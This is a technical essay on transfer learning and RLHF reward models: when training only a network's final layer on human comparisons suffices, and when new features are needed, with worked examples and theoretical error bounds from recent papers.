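# When human feedback on a model's final layer is enough, and when a new task needs new representations first

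## Features, coefficients and human feedback

A pretrained model is a neural network that engineers have trained once, at great expense, on a large and general body of data such as photographs or web text. It is mostly used by adapting it to a narrower task with much less data, which is called transfer learning. Adaptation can change only the last layers of the network or all of it. It can use examples of the task done correctly, or the judgements of people who compare the network's outputs and pick the better one. Judgements are easy to collect, but each carries little information, so how well they work depends largely on whether the network already computes what the new task needs. If it does, training only has to find a set of weights for combining those features; otherwise, earlier layers have to change.

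### The network as a weighted sum

Most modern networks end in the same way. The lower layers turn the input x into a list of numbers, and a last linear layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)

Each φᵢ(x) is a feature, a quantity that the network computes from its input and passes to the final layer. Together, the features form the representation, φ(x). The weights w are the coefficients, and the layers below the final one are the backbone. *Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2025), a theoretical study of transfer, starts from this formula and leaves the features general, so that φ can stand for the last hidden activations of a deep network. The features are usually complicated functions of the input, but the final layer can only compute a weighted sum of them.

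The final layer of an image classifier holds one list of coefficients for each category, and the classifier picks the category with the highest score. *DINOv3* (2025) trained a backbone with seven billion parameters using only images without category labels. The backbone outputs 4,096 features. A linear classifier trained on these features for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, reached 88.4% accuracy on the validation images. Such a classifier has about four million coefficients, less than a thousandth of the number of parameters in the backbone.

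A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how well people would like the response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the typical construction, which replaces the last layer of a pretrained language model with a linear map from the final hidden state to one score. Here φ is that hidden state, usually read at the last token of the response, and w is a single list of coefficients, called the reward head.

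A language model that generates text has a much larger final layer, with one list of coefficients for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. In the notation of *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), the hidden state h at a given position takes the place of φ, and token v receives the score w_v·h, where w_v is its list of coefficients. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so the final layer cannot represent every possible distribution over tokens. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck.

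Nobody assigns meanings to the 4,096 numbers, and a human concept such as politeness need not correspond to any single one of them. It may be spread over hundreds, and a suitable weighting will still recover it. So "the needed features are present" means that some choice of w brings w·φ(x) close to the new target. The out-of-span error is the part of the target that no choice of w can express.

### Which layers change, and on what data

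Linear transfer holds the backbone fixed and trains only the final layer on the new task. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) calls this linear probing, and calls the final layer the "head". Full fine-tuning trains all the layers, starting from their pretrained values. Full fine-tuning of *DINOv2* (2023), the predecessor of the image model above, raised ImageNet accuracy by a little more than two percentage points over a linear classifier on the frozen backbone. The developers took this small gain as a sign that the features were already good.

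Neither figure shows whether pretraining helped. Testing that requires a third network with the same architecture that learns the new task from random initial values. Tahir and colleagues measure transfer against this baseline and call transfer negative when the pretrained network does worse.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) use different data. Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to reproduce demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) defines each training item as a prompt paired with a "golden response". Training raises the average log-probability of the tokens in that response, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. RLHF uses people's judgements of the model's own outputs. A reward model learns to predict those judgements, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then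 adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher.

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. The later stages go back to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on hired labellers' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the resulting comparisons. Finally, the language model generated answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning raised the scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model from the first step. Training recipes have since grown longer, and many now include reinforcement learning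 on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

This procedure does not confine the effect of comparisons to the final layer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that Lambert still revises, describes reward modelling as fine-tuning a language model on preference data, with a small linear head added. The comparisons therefore train the backbone too, unless someone freezes it. Lambert also writes that supervised fine-tuning is largely about learning features in language, and preference tuning largely about style. This suggests a division of labour, but he uses "features" more loosely there, for patterns in text, so his remark does not settle which layers each kind of data can usefully change.

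### What a comparison provides

A comparison is a person's judgement that one of two outputs is better. To learn from comparisons one needs a rule that connects them to scores, and the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output y a strength p(y) > 0, and sets the probability that a judge prefers y to y' at p(y) / (p(y) + p(y')). Writing the strength as e^r(y), where r is the reward, and dividing through gives the form that *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) and most other work in the field use:

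P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Both rewards are for the same prompt, which the notation leaves out. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change these probabilities, so only the differences between rewards matter. Training finds the parameters that make the observed judgements most probable, by minimising −log σ(r(y) − r(y')) over pairs in which people preferred y.

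Now substitute r(y) = w·φ(y). The gap between two rewards becomes w·(φ(y) − φ(y')), a weighted sum of the differences between the features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, and with a frozen backbone this is literally true: the problem is an ordinary logistic regression with one coefficient per feature. A single training step on one comparison moves the coefficients in proportion to

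(1 − σ(r(y) − r(y'))) × (φ(y) − φ(y'))

The left-hand factor is near zero when the model already ranks the pair correctly and with confidence, so most of the change in the coefficients comes from pairs it ranks wrongly or with little confidence. The right-hand factor sets the direction of the change. A feature with the same value in both outputs adds nothing to this factor, so its coefficient does not change.

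The Bradley–Terry formula is an idealisation because it assumes that a single hidden score underlies everyone's choices. Real judgements are noisier and less uniform. In the InstructGPT project, two labellers agreed about 73% of the time. In a separate experiment from the same project, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70% accuracy.

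Labelled data can show a model an answer that the model did not produce, but a comparison only ranks two outputs that it already produced. Suppose someone asks a model when the Berlin Wall fell. A demonstration includes the answer, 1989. If the model produces two answers, 1987 and 1991, a person can say which is less bad, but the comparison does not include 1989. A comparison also carries at most one bit of information, because it is a choice between two options, whereas a demonstration specifies every token of a response.

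In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out that comparisons are much easier to give than demonstrations and do not require the person to perform the task nearly optimally. For example, someone who cannot write a good sonnet may still recognise the better of two. They add that methods which infer a goal from demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and that feedback can refine abilities a model first acquired by imitation.

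### Length, politeness and accuracy

A toy reward model with two features illustrates the difference between missing coefficients and missing features. The features are a response's length in hundreds of words, with a coefficient of 1, and its politeness on a scale from 0 to 1, with a coefficient of 0.5. Response A is 200 words long and curt (politeness 0), so its reward is 1×2 + 0.5×0 = 2. Response B is 100 words long and polite (politeness 1), so its reward is 1×1 + 0.5×1 = 1.5. The model gives B only a 38% chance of being preferred to A.

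Suppose that people now want politeness to count for more. Raising its coefficient from 0.5 to 2, with the features unchanged, lifts the reward of B to 3 and leaves A at 2, so the predicted chance that people prefer B rises to 73%. Comparisons can supply the new coefficient, but the choice of pairs matters. If a labeller prefers B to A, the difference in features is −1 for length and +1 for politeness, so the training step raises the politeness coefficient and lowers the length coefficient by the same amount. If the two responses had been equally long, only the politeness coefficient would have changed.

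Next, suppose people want factual accuracy. Responses C and D are identical except that C gives the right date for the fall of the Berlin Wall and D gives the wrong one. They have the same length and politeness, so φ(C) = φ(D), and their rewards are equal whatever the coefficients. The predicted probability that people prefer C therefore stays at 50%. Because the difference in features is zero, the training step is also zero, and even ten thousand comparisons of this kind would not change the final layer.

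In practice the failure can be harder to see. If accurate responses in the training data also tend to be longer, training on the comparisons will raise the coefficient on length, and the reward model will seem to have learned accuracy while the correlation holds. But it will also give high scores to long false answers. Testing it on held-out comparisons from the same source would not reveal the problem, because length and accuracy are correlated there too.

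### Three separate questions

The example separates three questions that are easy to run together, and a result that settles one of them can leave the others open.

*Are the needed features present?* The answer depends only on φ, not on human feedback. A direct test is to train the final layer on plenty of correct labels and measure how well it performs. The ImageNet result for *DINOv3* is evidence of this kind. It shows that some weighting of the frozen features separates the categories well, but not that people could have found those four million coefficients by comparing outputs. A poor result is harder to interpret, because there may have been too few labels or the training may have been inadequate.

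If a good w exists, whether comparisons can find it depends on how many coefficients there are to set, how noisy the judgements are, and whether the pairs that people see differ in the relevant features. Our toy model had two coefficients, but a real reward head has thousands, and most of the practical difficulty comes from that difference.

Feedback cannot create missing features if the backbone is frozen, but it may be able to if every layer is trained. Comparing C and D leaves the coefficients unchanged, but the loss still falls if C's reward rises and D's drops. Training the backbone can move the rewards this way because the two texts differ, even though their features are the same. It pushes C's features along w and D's in the opposite direction. In the toy model, this means computing a greater "length" and "politeness" for the true answer than for the false one, so accuracy could only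 be represented by distorting the two existing features. A real representation has far more dimensions. Only experiments can determine whether the backbone then learns a general feature for accuracy or just a quirk that happens to fit the training pairs.

The final layer also affects what training signal reaches the backbone. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that in language models the signal passes through the same narrow connection that causes the softmax bottleneck, and comes out severely distorted. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that the final layer learns quickly during reinforcement learning, based on how far groups of parameters moved from their supervised values. It proposes training this layer first and then all the parameters together. The finding fits the idea that much of the early change in reinforcement learning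 is to the coefficients, but distance moved is a crude measure, because a small change in the backbone can matter more than a large one in the final layer.

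## When frozen features are enough: the theory of transfer

New coefficients are enough for a new task when some weighted sum of the frozen features comes close to the task's target. Nobody can calculate exactly how close it comes in a large network, so Tahir and colleagues studied deep linear networks, which are simple enough to solve on paper. They derived the expected error of linear transfer, full fine-tuning and training from scratch, then ran simulations to see whether a small nonlinear network behaves similarly.

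### How pretraining leaves a single feature

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, with no nonlinear step in between. However many layers it has, it can only compute functions of the form β·x, where x is the d-dimensional input and β is a list of d numbers. But the extra layers give it features that change during training, which is why the model is useful here.

The source task is to predict βₛ·x and the target task is to predict βₜ·x. Both vectors have length 1, so the angle θ between them measures how far the tasks differ. The tasks are identical at 0° and have nothing in common at 90°. The d entries of x are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Pretraining uses unlimited source data, while the target task has only n examples, whose labels contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (not the logistic function σ(z) of the Bradley–Terry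 model). Much depends on the ratio γ = n/d, the number of target examples per input dimension.

Pretraining teaches the network the source function βₛ·x perfectly. If training starts from very small weights, the network's d features retain no information about other directions. In a network with two layers, a feature matrix W and a final layer w, gradient descent with tiny steps keeps WᵀW − wwᵀ constant throughout training. This difference starts close to zero because the weights are small, so it stays close to zero, and WᵀW ≈ wwᵀ. All the columns of wwᵀ are multiples of w, so it has rank one, and W must have approximately rank one as well. Every feature is therefore approximately a multiple of the same quantity, which must be βₛ·x because that is what the whole network computes.

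So a network with 500 features effectively has only one. Tahir and colleagues call this feature sparsification, and a similar argument covers deeper networks. The effect depends on the starting weights being small. If they are large, training can fit the source task while barely moving the features from their random initial values. Theorists call this the lazy regime, and they call training that changes the features a lot the rich regime.

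### The error of linear transfer

With the backbone frozen, the final layer can only produce b(βₛ·x) for some number b. Linear transfer on a 500-dimensional problem has become the estimation of a single coefficient, and its expected error is

sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2)

Error here means the average squared difference between the network's output and the noise-free target on new inputs. A network that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

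The first term is the out-of-span error. The vector βₜ has a part along βₛ, of length cos θ, and a perpendicular part of length sin θ. The best choice of b, cos θ, reproduces the parallel part exactly, but no choice reproduces any of the perpendicular part. Its squared length, sin² θ, therefore stays in the error however many examples there are. This is 0.25 at 30° and 0.97 at 80°.

The second term is the error from estimating b from a finite sample, and it shrinks roughly as 1/n. It contains sin²θ as well as σ² because the part of the target that the feature cannot express acts like extra noise in the labels. A missing feature therefore increases both terms, although its effect on the second fades quickly as n grows.

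### Training from scratch and full fine-tuning

A network that starts from random weights has no out-of-span error in this model, since it can learn any direction. But it has to estimate d coefficients instead of one. Its expected error is

- for γ below 1: ((1 − γ)² + γσ²)/(1 − γ)
- for γ above 1: σ²/(γ − 1)

The upper formula can be written as (1 − γ) + γσ²/(1 − γ). When n is smaller than d, the examples cover only n of the d directions, and on average they reveal a fraction γ of the squared length of βₜ. Training from small weights sets the rest to zero, which adds 1 − γ to the error. The second term is the error from fitting label noise. It grows without bound as n approaches d, because the network then has barely enough coefficients to fit every label exactly, and some of them must be very large. Past that point the noise averages out and the error falls again. Statisticians call this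 pattern double descent.

Full fine-tuning adds (1 − γ)(1 − 2cos θ) to the scratch error for γ up to 1, and equals the scratch error beyond that. The extra term comes from the directions that the target examples do not cover, since fine-tuning and training from scratch reach the same answer in the others. In the uncovered directions, the fine-tuned weights keep their pretrained values, so the network's estimate there is βₛ, while a scratch-trained network's estimate is zero. The squared distance from βₜ to βₛ is 2 − 2cos θ and the squared distance from βₜ to zero is 1, so the pretrained estimate is better when cos θ exceeds ½, that is, when the tasks are within 60° of each other. Once n exceeds d, the examples cover every direction, and the fine-tuned network retains nothing from its pretraining.

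The 60° boundary assumes unlimited source data. If the source data are finite and noisy, the pretrained guess is less reliable, so the tasks have to be closer. For instance, with 1.2 source examples per dimension and source noise of 0.2, Tahir and colleagues' formula puts the boundary at about 53°. Without source noise, the boundary stays at 60° no matter how small the source dataset is.

### What the amount of data changes

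The table gives the expected errors for d = 500 and σ = 0.2.

| Target examples (n) | From scratch | Linear transfer, 30° | Fine-tuning, 30° | Linear transfer, 80° | Fine-tuning, 80° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.253 | 0.224 | 0.980 | 1.33 |
| 250 | 0.54 | 0.251 | 0.174 | 0.974 | 0.866 |
| 450 | 0.46 | 0.251 | 0.387 | 0.972 | 0.525 |
| 550 | 0.40 | 0.251 | 0.40 | 0.972 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.250 | 0.04 | 0.971 | 0.04 |

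With 100 examples and similar tasks, linear transfer and fine-tuning both cut the error by more than two thirds. When the tasks are 80° apart, both give negative transfer. Linear transfer is barely better than always answering zero, and fine-tuning is worse because it fills the 400 directions the examples don't cover with values from the wrong task.

With 1,000 examples, the ranking at 30° changes. Training from scratch now has an error of 0.04, while linear transfer's error is about six times higher, at 0.25. The features and tasks are the same in both rows. Linear transfer had already learned almost everything it could from the first 100 examples, and the next 900 lowered its error by only 0.003.

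Whether frozen features are "good enough" for a task therefore depends on how much target data there is. If the labels contain no noise, linear transfer in this model does worse than training from scratch (negative transfer) once γ exceeds cos²θ, the share of the target that the pretrained feature can express. At θ = 30° this share is 75%, so the break-even point would be 375 examples. Noise hurts the network trained from scratch more, so with σ = 0.2 the break-even point rises to about 580 examples.

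At 80°, linear transfer beats training from scratch only between roughly 480 and 520 examples, a window the table does not show. A similar window exists even at 90°, where the pretrained feature is worthless. There linear transfer learns a coefficient near zero and has an error of about 1, but noise near n = d pushes the scratch-trained network's error even higher. Tahir and colleagues call this anomalous positive transfer. In their simulations it disappeared when they trained the scratch network with a well-chosen amount of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In experiments on real models too, a pretrained network can appear to transfer well only because the baseline was poorly trained.

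### Ridge penalties and distances between datasets

Since overfitting does so much damage in this model, one might hope to rescue linear transfer with a ridge penalty, which adds (λ/2)|w|² to the training loss and so keeps the coefficients small. It makes matters worse. With many target examples, the error becomes

1 − cos²θ × (1 + 2λ)/(1 + λ)²

which rises with λ. At 30°, a penalty of λ = 1 raises the error from 0.25 to 0.44. Ridge penalties usually help when there are many poorly estimated coefficients, because damping the noise in all of them is worth a small loss of signal. Here there is one coefficient, and it carries the signal. In any case a penalty can only change the choice of w, so it cannot reduce the out-of-span error.

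Tahir and colleagues prove that another common way of trying to predict transfer, measuring how much the source and target datasets differ without looking inside the network, can fail completely. They show that two tasks can use exactly the same features and still have an arbitrarily large Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For instance, if the target function were the source function multiplied by −10, the labels would look very different, but linear transfer would only have to change a coefficient.

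In the model above, the divergence between the two tasks is (1 − cos θ)/σ². With σ = 0.2, it is 25 when the tasks are at right angles and 50 when they point in opposite directions. Linear transfer is useless at 90° but solves opposite tasks almost perfectly (sin²θ is zero at 180°), even though their divergence is twice as large. For a reward model, opposite tasks would correspond to people switching from liking long responses to liking short ones.

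Their theorem also covers the Dudley metric, another distance between distributions, but the claim as stated is too strong for that metric, which can never exceed 2. The argument still holds because it needs only the Kullback–Leibler case. Distances between datasets may well still correlate with transfer in a particular collection of tasks, but this is not guaranteed, because the distances don't depend on which features the network has learned.

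### Removing neurons from a nonlinear teacher

Real networks are nonlinear, so the formulas don't apply to them directly. The closest nonlinear test in the same paper uses networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. A fixed "teacher" network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons generates noiseless labels for the target task. To create the source task, Tahir and colleagues randomly deleted a fraction μ of the teacher's neurons. At μ = 0.3, for example, a "student" network pretrains on a function built from 70 neurons and then has to transfer to one built from all 100. The student has 1,000 hidden neurons, which gives it ample capacity for features that the source task doesn't need.

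The student did not keep them in any useful form. The researchers computed the similarity between pairs of inputs from the student's features and from the source teacher's neurons, and the two sets of similarities were nearly identical. This is the nonlinear counterpart of the shrinking to βₛ. They then calculated the out-of-span error by projecting the target function onto the space of functions that the student's features can express and measuring the remainder, which rose steadily with μ.

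There was no formula for the scratch-trained student's error, but the measured error fell roughly in proportion to n^−1.18. Setting this curve equal to the out-of-span error estimates the number of examples at which linear transfer stops outperforming training from scratch. The estimate matched the simulations better as n grew, as expected, since it ignores the error from estimating the coefficients, which shrinks with more examples. It also implies that halving the out-of-span error multiplies this number by about 1.8.

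I find no reason in this setup to expect the exponent to carry over to other networks.

The method for estimating the break-even point applies more generally, because it requires only an out-of-span error and a measured learning curve for the network trained from scratch.

Tahir and colleagues used the same setup to test a way of avoiding negative transfer during pretraining. They set μ = 0.9, so the source task used only 10 of the 100 neurons, and an ordinary pretrained student transferred badly at nearly every dataset size. They then added a penalty for moving the hidden weights away from their random initial values, which left the student with a broader mix of features. The best of these students avoided negative transfer. However, the researchers chose the penalty's strength using the error on the target task, so the experiment shows that a good setting exists but not how to find it before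 the target is known.

### Many source tasks

The linear network learns only one feature from a single source task because the task gives evidence about only one direction. Several tasks can give evidence about several directions if they differ in the right way, a condition that *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) makes precise. The paper assumes that T source tasks and the target task all depend on the same k features, but that each task combines them differently. The learner estimates the features from N examples of each source task, freezes them, and fits only the last step on n examples of the target task.

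The condition is called task diversity. A candidate representation's excess loss on a task is how much worse it does than the true features after the final layer is refit for that task. The source tasks have diversity ν if, for every candidate representation, the excess loss on the worst possible new task is at most 1/ν times the average excess loss on the source tasks, plus a small allowance. When ν is close to zero, a representation can do well on every source task and still fail on a new one.

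With linear final layers, the source tasks are diverse enough only if their coefficient vectors span all k dimensions. Suppose the true features are length and politeness, and one source task weights them 2 to 1 while another weights them 1 to 2. Source data from both tasks can reveal both features. Diversity is measured as the smallest eigenvalue of the average of the matrices wwᵀ, which here is 0.5. If the second task had weighted the features 4 to 2, it would only have rescaled the first. The diversity would then be zero, and no amount of source data would separate politeness from length.

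When the source tasks are diverse, the savings on the target task can be large. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, obtained an error of order

dk/(NT) + k/n

for features that are linear in the input. The cost of learning the features falls with NT, the total number of source examples, so the tasks can pool their data. The cost on the target depends on k and not on d. With 500 input dimensions and 5 features, the target task needs examples in the order of 5 instead of 500, apart from constants that the formula leaves out.

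Tripuraneni and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression, where the labels are yes or no. With enough source data, their bound on the target error scales as √(k/n), compared with √(d/n) for a learner that ignores the source tasks. The full bound also contains a term of order √(k/N)/ν, which does not shrink as the number of tasks grows, so adding tasks with only a few examples each is not enough to make the guarantee tight. Of these results, the one for logistic regression is the closest to learning from human comparisons, which leads to the same kind of problem when the backbone is frozen.

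These are upper bounds, so a learner may do better. More importantly, they assume that the target depends on the shared features, which removes the out-of-span error except for any error in estimating those features. The bounds show how much data is enough to learn the coefficients if the right features exist, but not whether a given pretrained network has them.

*On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (Zhang, Moniri and colleagues, 2025) connects the two lines of work. It bounds the error of a refitted final layer by a term proportional to the squared distance between the learned and true feature spaces, plus a noise term that scales as k/n. With one feature, the distance is sin θ, so the bound has the same form as the error of linear transfer above. Both have a fixed term from imperfect features and a shrinking term from estimating the coefficients.

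### Missing features and faint ones

The sparsified network is an extreme case in which only one direction remains. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) analyze the intermediate cases in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*. They study networks with infinitely many neurons per layer, scaled so that the features still change during training, with a "richness" parameter that controls how much they change. Part of their work covers linear networks whose features stay frozen after pretraining. They call the next step fine-tuning, but this report calls it linear transfer because it trains only the final layer.

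With unlimited source data, their pretrained network still responds to every input direction. It responds more strongly to βₛ, by an amount χ that grows with the richness. If the labels contain no noise and γ is below 1, the target error can be written as

(1 − γ) × [1 − cos²θ × (1 − 1/(1 + χγ)²)]

At χ = 0 this is 1 − γ, the error without pretraining. The bracket is at most 1, so pretraining never increases the error, even when the tasks are nearly unrelated.

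This result differs from the negative transfer that Tahir and colleagues found because the network here keeps the other directions, while theirs keeps only βₛ. Keeping them raises the error slightly when the tasks are similar and lowers it considerably when they are not. With γ = 0.2 again and χ = 10, the error is 0.267 at 30°, compared with 0.25 for a network that has kept only βₛ, and 0.779 at 80°, compared with 0.97. The error also continues to fall as target examples accumulate, because the final layer can give a large coefficient to a faint feature, though not to an absent one. A poor result from linear transfer on a small dataset might therefore mean that the needed features are faint or that they are absent, and one way to tell is to add data and see whether the error levels off.

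Pretraining in the extremely rich regime again collapses the features into one. With plenty of source data, the error is sin²θ, as before. With less source data, the remaining feature is a mixture of βₛ and a random direction that depends on the particular sample. If there are half as many source examples as input dimensions, and the random direction is unrelated to the target, the error is 1 − ½cos²θ. This error is 0.5 even when the target is identical to the source, and more target data does not reduce it. Less extreme pretraining on limited source data can also cause negative transfer for the same reason.

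Lauditi and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In one experiment, they pretrained on 10,000 images from two classes and then trained all layers on 200 images from two others. Pretraining lowered the test error at every level of richness they tried when training on the target task. In another experiment, they froze the features after pretraining, and the advantage of richer pretraining was largest with few target images and faded as their number grew. Both results fit the theory, though the networks had two layers and the dataset is easy.

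Their experiments with polynomials are harder to explain by angles alone. Pretraining on β·x helped a network learn (β·x)², even though the two functions are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs. Both depend on the same direction, and since every layer was free to change, the network could reuse that direction and learn a new function of it. In the other experiment, the source was a polynomial of degree five and the target one of degree two, along directions with an overlap of 0.8. Pretraining brought no benefit there, even though the directions were close. The researchers attribute this to the pretrained features having specialised in rapid variations that the simpler target does not contain.

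### Gaussian inputs and numerical labels

Most of the exact formulas above assume Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction. Real data do not fit this assumption, and it affects which features a network learns. Zhang and colleagues analysed a single gradient step on the hidden layer of a two-layer network whose target depends on one direction. The step finds that direction when the variances are equal and there is plenty of data, but it fails when the variances are unequal, even with unlimited data. If half the input coordinates have a variance of 1 and the other half a variance of 9, their formula gives a correlation of 0.78 between the learned and true directions, or an angle of about 39°. Rescaling the gradient to account for the variances corrects the error. One step is much less than full training, but the result suggests that a network may lack a feature because of how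 the optimiser works, and not only because the source task did not require it.

Tahir and colleagues also draw the source and target inputs from the same distribution, so only the function to be learned changes. Their model therefore leaves out the damage that fine-tuning can do to features needed on unfamiliar inputs.

The most important gap for human feedback is that every target example in their model has a numerical label, which comparisons do not supply. The formulas for the error added by estimating b, and the break-even points that depend on them, therefore do not carry over. The out-of-span error still applies, because it depends on the features and the target, not on how the coefficients are chosen. It can also be expressed as a limit on agreement in comparisons. For Gaussian inputs, two linear scores at an angle θ rank a random pair the same way with probability 1 − θ/180°. A reward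 model whose only feature lies at 30° to what people want would agree with a noise-free judge on at most 83% of pairs, and one at 80° on at most 56%, however many comparisons people supplied.

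## What comparisons can and cannot teach a final layer

With a frozen backbone, comparisons can only change the coefficients in the final layer. Collecting more comparisons can make it possible to estimate those coefficients even when there are many features, and choosing comparisons better can test features that earlier pairs did not. Neither can add a feature that the backbone does not compute.

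### Fitting the coefficients

If x is the features of the preferred output minus those of the rejected one, training chooses w to minimise the average of −log σ(w·x), which is the logistic regression introduced earlier. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, uses the name Bradley–Terry regression instead. The original Bradley–Terry method gives each item its own strength, as in a ranking of chess players. In the regression, all outputs share the same coefficients, so the reward head can score a response that nobody has compared.

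The curvature of this loss is the average of p(1 − p)xxᵀ, where p = σ(w·x) is the predicted probability. This curvature is never negative in any direction, so the loss is convex, and training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not a global minimum. If a reward head performs badly after enough training steps, the cause must be the comparisons or the features. Training every layer removes this guarantee. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses both cases, and its error bound for nonlinear rewards contains a term that does not shrink as comparisons accumulate.

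Convexity does not prevent overfitting. If some w reproduces every judgement in the training data, including the mistaken ones, the loss keeps falling as w grows, so training needs a limit or a penalty on the size of w. Such a w usually exists when there are fewer comparisons than features, and almost always does with 800 comparisons and 2,048 features.

### Three comparisons and two features

A convex loss can also be flat in some directions, and the judgements do not determine w in those directions. For example, a labeller might compare three pairs of responses for the toy reward model from earlier, which measures length in hundreds of words and politeness from 0 to 1. The table gives three possible sets of pairs, with the difference within each pair written as (length, politeness).

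| Differences in the three pairs | What the judgements can determine |
|---|---|
| (1, 0), (2, 0), (−1, 0) | The length coefficient only |
| (1, 0.5), (2, 1), (−1, −0.5) | Length coefficient + 0.5 × politeness coefficient |
| (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) | Both coefficients |

In the top row, the paired responses are always equally polite, so the judgements provide no evidence about politeness. In the middle row, both features differ in every pair, but always in the same proportion, so raising the length coefficient by 1 and lowering the politeness coefficient by 2 leaves every prediction unchanged. We can separate the effects of length and politeness only in the bottom row, and with just three judgements the estimates would be very rough.

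Comparisons provide evidence about the final layer's weights, w, only along the directions spanned by the differences between the compared outputs' features. Gradient descent leaves the rest of w at its initial value, and a ridge penalty pulls it to zero, but neither value comes from human feedback. If a reward head has 2,048 features, 800 comparisons provide no evidence about w in at least 1,248 independent directions.

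An undetermined coefficient can be harmless. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them reveals nothing about the first coefficient, but choosing between them doesn't require it. An undetermined coefficient becomes a problem when new outputs differ in a feature that was the same within every compared pair.

### Error rates and coverage

Zhu and colleagues assume that φ is fixed, that the true reward is exactly w*·φ, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Let d now stand for the number of features. If the differences span every direction, then with probability at least 1 − δ the fitted coefficients ŵ satisfy

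‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) )

where n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gap, averaged over the pairs that people compared. Twice as many features therefore require about twice as many comparisons for the same error, and halving the error takes four times as many.

The quantity γ is the value of p(1 − p) for the most one-sided pair that the assumptions allow. It is 0.105 if no reward gap can exceed 2, but 0.0025 if gaps can reach 6. When one output is far better, nearly everyone picks it, so their choices give little information about how much better it is. Since γ depends on this extreme pair rather than a typical one, the bound can be very loose when a few gaps are large.

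A policy (a model that chooses outputs) that maximises the learned reward can choose badly even when the reward's error on the compared pairs is small. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example that has four possible responses. The version below omits a third feature, which is zero for all four. The true coefficients on the other two features are −1 and 0.1.

| Response | Features | True reward |
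|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

People compare A with B n − 1 times, and B with C only once. C is better than B, but there is a 27% chance that the judge picks B. If that happens, the fitted coefficient on the first feature is positive, so the policy chooses A or B and loses at least 1 relative to D. A larger n does not help, because all the extra comparisons are between A and B. Zhu and colleagues show that the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n. Held-out comparisons from the same source would hardly reveal the problem, since nearly all would also be between A and B.

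Their remedy is to judge each policy pessimistically, by the lowest expected reward still consistent with the comparisons. The first feature varied in only one comparison, so its coefficient could plausibly be very negative, which counts against A and B. The second feature varied in all the others, so the estimate for D is reliable. The loss now shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In general, the guarantee multiplies the √(d/n) error by a coverage factor, which is large when the features of the best outputs lie in directions in which the compared pairs rarely differed.

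This calculation is impractical for a large network. Zhu and colleagues argue that InstructGPT's penalty for drifting from the starting model serves a similar purpose, because it keeps the model's responses close to the kind that people compared.

### When only a few features matter

A bound proportional to d is discouraging for language models, whose final layers receive thousands of features. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, ask how much easier the problem becomes if only k of the true coefficients are nonzero. The best achievable squared error falls from order d/n to order

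(k/n) log(d/k)

If only 100 of 2,048 features matter, k log(d/k) is about 300, so the reward head would need roughly a seventh as many comparisons as it would if all of them mattered, ignoring constants. The log factor is there because we don't know in advance which 100 matter.

The estimator that achieves this rate has to search every set of k features, which is infeasible. A practical substitute adds β(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) to the loss. This ℓ1 penalty keeps the problem convex and sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Yao and colleagues prove that its squared error is of order (k/n) log d, nearly as good, provided that the differences do not make small groups of features almost interchangeable. Without that condition, they prove only a bound of the order of the square root of this rate. The hidden features of a language model are often strongly correlated, so the weaker bound may be the relevant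 one.

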